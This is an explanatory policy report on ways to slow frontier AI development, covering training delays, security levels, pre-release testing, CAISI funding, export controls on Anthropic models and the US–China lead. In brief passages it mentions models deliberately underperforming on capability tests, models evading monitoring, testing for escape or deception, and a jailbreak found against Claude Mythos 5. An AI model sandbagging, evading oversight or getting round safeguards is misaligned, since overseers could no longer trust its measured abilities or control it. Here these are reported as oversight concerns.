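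The company is also postponing part of the training of its next model, a delay that Lotz (2026) reports in the headline of *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, will begin in January 2027 at the earliest instead of November 2026, while Anthropic improves its security and alignment work. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei considers six weeks a lot when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, Lifland's model estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. A company can make up most of a six-week delay when it develops its next model.

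### Evaluators inside the company

All of these limits depend on someone knowing what happens inside a company. Embedded evaluators could read the computing logs, see which models the researchers use, and judge whether the safeguards work as the company says.

Inspectors would work inside AI companies for the same reason that examiners work inside banks. A bank can look healthy from outside while its loans are going bad, and its published accounts may reveal the trouble too late. Examiners can read internal records and question staff. An AI company's most dangerous model may likewise be one it has not released, and tests before release would come too late to catch it.

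Bank examiners work for agencies that can give orders. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until the bank fixed its internal controls, and it did not lift the limit until 2025. Amodei wants something close to this for AI, a limit on growth that ends when the company becomes safer. For now, though, evaluators work at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic promised in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to bring them in from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They will track how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. If they found that Anthropic was going too fast, they could report the problem but could not order the company to slow down.

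### Measuring capability

Capability thresholds need a measure that every company accepts. The AI Futures Project suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. A regulator could add secret tests so that companies could not train their models to pass them. A company might teach its model to do badly on purpose. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch this by giving the model extra training on research tasks to see whether hidden skill appeared. It thinks they could also use AI to search the company's research for signs that it had taught the model to do badly.

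In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Companies would agree on common limits based partly on loss, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

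The biggest drawback of loss as a measure of capability is that it leaves out what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which the model practices tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models show how much loss leaves out. A higher score on Anthropic's capability index means a more capable model.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
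|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but is less capable than o1. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

Companies could also shift their measured loss by rearranging their training or changing the format of the test. A limit on loss would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Each company currently measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies are improving but can't tell which one is ahead. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

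How much AI speeds up research matters most for a limit on self-improvement, and it may be the hardest of these to measure. METR studied it from inside Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A law could give a regulator access to that evidence, but it would still be hard to interpret, since researchers at both METR and Anthropic had seen it and remained very unsure what it showed overall.

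## Would security and testing requirements slow the race?

Governments have long experience of guarding secrets and testing dangerous products, so rules on securing and testing AI models would probably be easier to pass than a speed limit on AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both included such rules in the plans they published in June 2026. Even some opponents of AI regulation favor security rules. In 2024, a commentary in City Journal, a conservative magazine, attacked President Biden's AI policies as overregulation but called for strict cybersecurity standards at companies building the most powerful models.

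Security and testing requirements don't directly limit how fast companies develop AI. Companies would slow down considerably if they had to meet the requirements before developing more capable models, and much less if they could keep developing them while they worked to comply.

### Five levels of security

RAND (2024) defined five levels of protection for model weights, based on the attacker each should stop. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

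| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying harder |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, integrity tests for some staff |
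| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret material |

Many companies already take the measures at the lower security levels. Level 4 reduces productivity and convenience far more, because the company has to limit access to the model weights to a few routes that it can check thoroughly. At level 5, someone supervises every person who comes near the weights. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

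RAND's experts mostly agreed about the first two levels but not about the top two. Some believed that level 3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. A law that required a fixed list of measures could therefore be wasteful or inadequate, and it might not be clear which until a theft succeeded.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted detailed rules for level 5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, with advice from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. A company would keep the weights of its most dangerous models in "enclaves", each inside one facility, and run only code that it had tested and approved. Staff would go through one of five grades of vetting, depending on what they could access. The group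 wants companies to be able to adopt these rules by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Some of the work has to start now, because chipmakers need years to develop the necessary hardware.

Companies' security now seems to be "broadly equivalent" to level 3, with a few measures from level 4, according to the 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The essay also listed recent lapses at Anthropic. In March the company accidentally revealed information about Claude Mythos and published source code for its programming tool. In April outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Mythos on the day its limited release began. Using a model without permission is much less serious than copying its weights, but these are basic mistakes for a company that needs to keep out foreign spies.

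Weak security also undermines other safeguards. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said their best models might help extremists make biological weapons, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*. The companies rely on filters to block dangerous answers, but anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the filters.

### How a common security rule could help

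A company pays for its own security, but if someone steals its model and uses it in an attack, the public suffers much of the harm. IFP called the resulting underinvestment a "market failure". It proposed in 2025 that the government help companies build data centers faster in return for strong security, which would make protecting models "a sensible commercial decision". A federal requirement would also bind companies that might refuse that bargain because they could get permits and electricity elsewhere.

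Suppose, for illustration, that moving to security level 4 would delay a company by two months. The figures in Gan's model imply that if it moved alone, its odds of beating each rival would fall by about 14%. If a rule delayed every company by two months, nobody's odds would change. In practice, a company with weak security would lose more time than one that was nearly ready, but under the rule, taking security seriously would no longer put a company at a disadvantage.

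It is harder to estimate how much the rule would slow the whole industry. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how much the stricter measures would reduce productivity. Even a large loss might not delay companies for long while they keep adding chips. If security made a company's research computing a fifth less useful, and its computing doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, growth would make up the loss in about two months.

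A security rule could cause a much longer delay if companies had to comply before going further. Anthropic already recommends roughly level 4 security for any company whose models can automate AI research. If Congress made that recommendation binding, a company at level 3 could not use such a model until it improved its security. The first company to comply would gain a lead, so companies would have a reason to compete on security instead of neglecting it.

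Some level 5 measures could also limit the size of models. Thiergart and colleagues would restrict the data leaving each enclave so tightly that training one model across several sites might become infeasible. A company that needed several data centers for its next model would then have to build a single larger data center or find another way to train.

### How it could make the race worse

Protecting a model also protects the prize for winning the race. In Gan's model, a company acting alone accepts a month of delay only if the month removes at least 8.25% of danger. Now suppose thefts were so common that they halved the value of the prize. The prize would fall from a half to a third of everything at stake, and the hurdle would become

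0.75% + (15% × 1/3) = 5.75% a month.

Perfect security would restore the larger prize and the higher hurdle, so each company would be less willing to slow down alone. But a thief might use the stolen model to join the race, and a fourth company raises the hurdle in Gan's model to 10.6%. Better security would therefore help restrain the race if it kept out a serious competitor, but could intensify the race if it only made winning more valuable. This is an inference from Gan's formula, and nobody has observed either effect.

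Rules about research secrets could have a similar drawback. Methods are harder to protect than weights because an employee can reveal some of them in a brief conversation, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out. Rules strict enough to stop such leaks to China would also stop American companies from learning one another's methods. A lead might then last longer, which would make it more valuable.

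Strict security might also drive out smaller companies, since they need secure buildings and vetted staff as much as large ones do. That could slow the race, because companies in Gan's model race less hard when they have fewer rivals. But customers would have less choice, and the remaining companies would have more power.

The strictest rules might also encourage companies to keep their best models for internal use, because a model on an isolated network cannot serve customers over the internet. RAND made an exception for models in commercial use because serving customers at level 5 still required more research. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as companies get close to fully automating AI research, using a model for internal research will become worth more than selling access to it. A company might then accept the isolated network, give up some sales and continue automating its research.

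### What a failed test can lead to

Evaluators test a model before release by giving it tasks such as breaking into a computer system, or by asking it questions whose answers would help someone make a biological weapon. A low score does not prove that the model is safe, because its performance depends partly on the tools and instructions it gets. IFP explained in 2026 that evaluators have to experiment with different setups to find out what a model can do. They also have to read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to check, for example, whether it failed because the question was flawed. Testing for loss of control is even harder, because evaluators must predict how a model will behave when it has real opportunities to escape or deceive people, and they have no agreed method for doing this.

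How much a test slows a company depends on what happens after a bad result. If the evaluators only write a report, the company may be embarrassed, but it can still release the model, and it has a strong reason to if a rival is close behind. If the company has to fix the problem and pass a second test, it loses the time the fix takes. The power to refuse a release could affect decisions much earlier, because a company has less reason to spend billions training a model it may never be allowed to sell, unless it also works out how to make the model safe.

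A required test could protect careful companies even if every model passed it. A company that still tested for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, would give its rivals a large advantage. A minimum testing period for all companies would remove that advantage. It would delay every release, but companies could train their next models in the meantime, so the pace of development might hardly change.

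### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal framework that would require companies to submit their most capable models to CAISI for testing before public release, once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI could recommend changes but not "approve or block deployments". The company would decide whether to release the model, and it would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff, the company could release the model "without penalty".

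Khan (2026) analyzed the blueprint provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology and considered the deadline a crucial weakness. Khan wrote that with such a deadline, the system "binds least when capacity is thinnest".

Suppose CAISI can test one model at a time, needs 30 days for each and has a deadline of 45 days. If three companies submit models on the same day, CAISI will finish on days 30, 60 and 90. Two of the companies can release their models on day 45, when CAISI is halfway through one and has not started the other. The numbers are invented, but companies in a race are likely to submit models at about the same time, because they hurry to answer one another's releases.

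Khan suggested giving CAISI enough money to keep up or granting it a time-limited extension when it is late. In the example, 45 more days would be enough for it to finish all three tests. Companies would lose time through no fault of their own, but the limit on the extension would stop an underfunded office from delaying a model indefinitely.

OpenAI's approach has a respectable argument behind it, which Khan acknowledged. If the government has no power to block a model, no single government censor stands between a company and the public. OpenAI would also bar federal agencies from using frontier models that had not been through a recognized evaluation, which would give companies some commercial reason to have their models tested. But the other penalties for ignoring a warning are bad publicity and legal liability, which cannot undo a catastrophe.

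Amodei took a different position later that month in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that the government be able to block or reverse a release if outside tests showed an unacceptable risk. He also wanted protections against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. These rules would stop a company from getting ahead by releasing a model that its rivals would have considered too dangerous to sell, though it could still get ahead by training one.

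### Can CAISI keep up?

CAISI has very little money for this work. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). IFP put the total at about $15 million by including part of a federal loan. It estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a limited program and $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. IFP estimated that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people, with nothing left for computing or contractors.

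*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reported that the administration had asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million for the fiscal year that began in October. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that figure insufficient and proposed $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment and conceded that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire.

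Khan thinks the main constraint on building a good testing office is the cost of experts, whom AI companies can pay far more than the government does. More money alone would not be enough, because CAISI hires only American citizens, according to NIST, which rules out many people who know how frontier models work. CAISI could save effort by testing the models itself. OpenAI wants it to certify private assessors as well, but Khan pointed out that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government might get started faster without first creating an industry of assessors.

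CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). ABC News put CAISI's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some hope closer ties to the White House will bring CAISI more money, while critics worry about its independence.

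By then CAISI had also stopped publishing its research. In June, Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI was under orders to stop releasing its findings on frontier models. Officials could still use secret results to block a dangerous model, if they had that power. But when results are secret, careless companies avoid public embarrassment from them, and companies get no reassurance from them that their rivals are being careful.

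### Models that companies use but do not sell

A test before release comes too late if the model is already dangerous inside the company. For example, a release test would not have covered the internal prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes other internal models, including some built for the company's own research, some with the usual safeguards removed, and a few deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. The essay warns that companies may never evaluate some of these models for dangerous abilities.

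A rule that applied only at release might encourage internal use. A company with a strong new model could put off the test, use the model to help build a better one, and sell something later. It would lose revenue but might gain a lead in research, and the temptation to do this would grow as AI took over more of the research. This is a prediction about incentives, since no American company has yet faced a mandatory federal release test.

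OpenAI's blueprint partly covers this gap. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine a company's most capable internal models, its security and monitoring, and its progress in automating AI research. They would report to CAISI, which would advise policymakers but could not stop the work. OpenAI did not say how often the assessors would come, which matters when models improve quickly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that capabilities on benchmark tasks were doubling at least every four months. At that rate, an assessor who came once a year would find capabilities on those tasks at least eight times as high as on the previous visit.

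Congress could close most of the gap by requiring a test before a company first uses a model internally, as Amodei's November principles would. But companies make many versions of each model, and testing them all would overwhelm an office of CAISI's size. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that companies automatically sort every internal model according to what it can do, which systems it can reach, and how much harm would follow if someone stole it or it turned against the company. Only the riskier ones would need full tests and stronger security. Embedded evaluators could check that the company had not left any models out.

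## Which powers has the federal government already used?

Mandatory tests and security levels would probably require an act of Congress, but the federal government has already acted without one. Since 2023 it has made AI developers report on their training, stopped one company from serving foreigners, shut that company out of military contracts and, according to press reports, asked at least two companies to halt a line of research. The research request apparently involved no legal order, and the other actions relied on laws passed before ChatGPT's release. Only the reporting requirement applied equally to every leading developer, and it did not limit how fast they could develop AI.

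### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to secure the goods the country needed for its defense. The Act lets the president require companies to fill government orders before those of other customers, and demand information from industry. President Biden used the power to demand information in his executive order of October 30, 2023. Any company that trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to send the Commerce Department the reports on training, security and safety tests that Belfield described.

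The same threshold applied to every company, so complying didn't put any of them at a disadvantage to a rival. But a company that filed its reports could still train as fast as it liked. The reports might have been most useful for enforcing a later limit on training speed, because a regulator can't limit training runs it doesn't know about.

Critics argued that a law meant to secure supplies for national defense did not authorize routine oversight of a civilian technology. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department had proposed but not finalized a regulation to make the reports quarterly.

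Another part of the Act might help with the antitrust problem by letting the president approve voluntary agreements among competitors that serve the national defense. Companies that follow such an agreement get a defense against antitrust suits. The government used this provision in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. An agreement to pace AI would go well beyond that use, since the Act exists mostly to increase production. The attorney general would also have to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Because joining would be voluntary, a company that preferred to race could stay out.

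### Executive Order 14409

An executive order instructs federal agencies. It can impose duties on companies only under a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president, as Biden's order did under the Defense Production Act. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, imposes no duties on AI developers.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and a voluntary scheme for the most capable ones. The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered" after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model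 to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, which might include companies that run critical infrastructure.

Trump ruled out using the order's section on frontier models to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That exclusion applies only to that section, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department therefore did not break the order when it demanded a license for two Anthropic models ten days later.

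The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order "voluntary in form" but thought it created a significant system for reviewing models before release. Congress could build on that system if it later made the review compulsory.

The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short. It also noted that the order relies on existing funds. A model that was very good at AI research but poor at hacking would not be covered. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling defense and intelligence agencies to work with industry to secure data centers and advanced AI, but that too relies on cooperation.

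The order treats all developers the same, but its testing, like other tests before release, probably does little to slow their research. A company in a hurry can also decline the testing and gain up to a month on rivals that accept it.

### The export controls on Anthropic

On June 9, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the government acted within about a day.

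On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to export either model or to let any foreign person use it, in the United States or abroad. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a U.S. official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

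Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

#### Was access an export?

The letter relied on two provisions of export law. One authorizes interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person, regardless of country.

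It is also doubtful whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. A person who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never receives the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with cloud computing, which the Commerce Department has treated as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another on the answers. But its rules already let foreigners in the United States receive the runnable version of a program, even though an engineer can sometimes work backward from it to the source code.

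An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Congress was already considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that some members thought the department lacked that authority.

#### How the controls ended

Anthropic disputed the danger as well. It found that many less capable models could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result. But if the result is right, the order took one company's product off the market without making the attack any harder. Other agencies did not formally review the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the law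 required no such review, S&P Global (2026) reported.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 he withdrew the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

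By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to help test them and significant computing power. Some of this continued earlier work. Still, Executive Order 14409 must look less voluntary to a company that has just had two models off the market for over two weeks.

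#### Did rivals gain?

Competitors could keep selling their best models while Anthropic could not, but it is hard to tell how much they gained. At least one of them also faced limits: Mayer Brown reported that another developer announced on June 26 that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. In July Anthropic dropped a plan to remove Fable from its subscriptions. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026), attributed this to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and perhaps from Kimi 3. So rivals were close behind, but they might have been just as close without the shutdown.

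The letter did not stop Anthropic from training its next model. Barring its foreign employees from Fable and Mythos may have slowed some research, at least until the June 26 exemption. The order interrupted one company's sales for less than three weeks and probably did not slow the race.

Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That would be a common rule, but it would restrict releases, not research. Mayer Brown suggested a more orderly possibility, in which the Commerce Department would identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control on any model that has them. This control would treat companies alike if courts accepted that giving someone access to a model is an export.

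### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department has power over AI companies because it is a large customer. It can set conditions in its contracts, and a supply chain security law lets it exclude a supplier it considers a risk.

The military began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Defense Department wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The department said it did not intend to use Claude for either, but months of negotiations failed. On March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that buying from Anthropic posed a supply chain risk, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. He eventually designated the company a supply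 chain risk under two laws, and Trump told all federal agencies to cut ties with it.

Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked Trump's wider ban. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously Hegseth's fear that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation.

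The two sides also disagreed about whether the department had to try a milder measure first. Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that the department could have stopped buying from the company, and that Congress requires agencies to consider less intrusive measures. The government's lawyer replied that the department had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, and Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case.

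This dispute was about how the military may use a model, not how fast companies build them. It hurt only Anthropic, which estimates its lost business at billions of dollars, and left competitors free to take the military contracts. It may even have discouraged restraint, because the government punished Anthropic for keeping a limit it had set for itself. Anthropic argued that the ruling would put other companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

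The department could also use its buying power to encourage care, by buying only from companies that had reached a certain level of security. But a company could ignore this condition if it cared more about winning the race than about military sales.

### The request to pause cryptography research

Encryption protects bank accounts and private messages with mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a practical amount of time. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results.

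The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further research left to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. Neither account mentions a legal order, so the companies were presumably free to refuse, and VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had paused. But in mid-November OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

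On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings, were keeping their methods secret, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They announced no pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

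Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). That is hard to reconcile with VandeHei's account. He says the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If he is right, the government's review of new models is much less voluntary in practice than Executive Order 14409 suggests, and its secrecy is open to separate objections.

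The reported request came closer to a common rule on research than anything else the government did in 2026, because it went to at least two leading companies at once. If each company dealt only with the NSA, they could also hold back together without negotiating with one another, and such negotiations might have broken antitrust law. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, added some pressure by reminding the companies of their promise in the White House Accord to act responsibly (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *AI labs confirm key encryption flaws, working with Trump admin to address*).

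But the request covered only one subject. A company that keeps making its models better at mathematics will probably also make them better at breaking codes, even unintentionally. Companies may also be less cooperative about AI research in general, because a lead in automated AI research could decide which of them wins, whereas broken encryption would hurt them all.

### Rasser's alternative to inaction or shutdown

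Rasser, writing in the national security publication War on the Rocks, argues that the United States has no trusted, standard way to judge the security risks of frontier models, and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. The government therefore falls back on emergency export controls and private pressure. Whether or not the Commerce Department was right about Fable, he thinks even sound evidence calls for a proper process, in which officials do not have to take one company's word over another's.

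Rasser wants Congress to create an agency to review the security of AI models, with emergency powers designed for the purpose, adequate resources and safeguards against capture by the companies. Allied countries could eventually recognize one another's reviews. He says he is not arguing for Anthropic's preferred policy, and that the same process would apply to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Amazon, Meta and any other developer whose models raised similar concerns. Some people expect industry or politicians to take over such an agency, but Rasser replies that, under the June order, one company's unverified claims already determined what happened to another's product.

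After the Amazon report, an agency with graduated powers might instead have checked whether other models were just as vulnerable, given Anthropic a deadline to block the technique, and suspended Fable only if the company missed the deadline. Anthropic built its filter in less than three weeks, and most customers could have used the model in the meantime. A temporary suspension would still have made sense if the first checks had found a serious danger.

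If the agency treated companies equally, a company would be less likely to fall behind its competitors just because its model happened to attract attention first. But to slow the race, the agency would need power over training and internal use as well as released models.

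## Would rules on American companies hand the lead to China?

Even an agency with power over training would have no authority over Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. President Trump has made this the center of his case against a slowdown. On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei called for one, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or be regulated. He replied that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

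Companies have made the same argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's March 2025 warning to the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Senator Ted Cruz said that year that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules.

The objection is serious. Automated AI research could turn a small lead into a large one, so a country that fell behind at the wrong moment might never catch up. The leading country would also be the first to find flaws in its own software and in everyone else's, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. Even people who fear a catastrophe more than they fear China have reason to worry, because a slowdown might move the most dangerous work to companies that American inspectors can't enter. Amodei himself told the Senate in 2023 that pausing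 American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values", as Abiri notes.

On this view, the United States is like the company in Gan's model that slows down alone. It would lose ground while its rivals' models remained dangerous. How much depends on the size of its lead and how fast Chinese developers could move without new American models to learn from.

### How large is the lead?

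The AI Futures Project, a group that favors a slowdown, judges that the United States leads China in AI capabilities by about 4 to 8 months. It thinks China would need about a year to close that gap if American development stopped, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American models and methods. Together, these estimates imply that China on its own would progress at between a third and two-thirds of the usual American pace.

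The kind of slowdown affects how soon China would catch up. Suppose American companies lead by six months of progress at their usual pace. If China progresses at c times that pace and a rule allows American companies s times that pace, China closes the gap in 6/(c − s) months, provided c is greater than s.

| Pace allowed to American companies | Time to catch up if China's own pace is 50% | Time to catch up if it is 75% |
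|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 8 months |
| 25% | 24 months | 12 months |
| 50% | Never | 24 months |

A rule that halved the American pace would therefore put the lead at much less risk than a complete halt would. Gan's rule with delay capped at 12 months, which lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, works out to an average pace of 60%. But the calculation assumes that China's pace stays the same, and Beijing might spend far more if it saw a chance to catch up. If the lead were four months instead of six, every time in the table would be a third shorter.

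The American lead looks smaller when measured by test scores. Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, which compared the best American and Chinese models on a site where users vote for the better of two answers. The American lead there fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year. These figures are old, and they don't measure how far behind Chinese models are in time. Once the best models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores converge even if one model is much better at harder work.

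The gap in computing power looks wider. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centers, and Colossus 2 is the world's largest. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. However, comparing two sites does not measure each country's total computing capacity. Chinese companies have also stockpiled foreign chips and gained access to others through cloud services.

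A company can build a strong model with less computing. In January 2025 DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors. Abiri thinks DeepSeek's full development cost was probably much higher. A shortage of chips would hurt China more once AI did most of the research, because a country with fewer chips can run fewer AI systems doing research at once.

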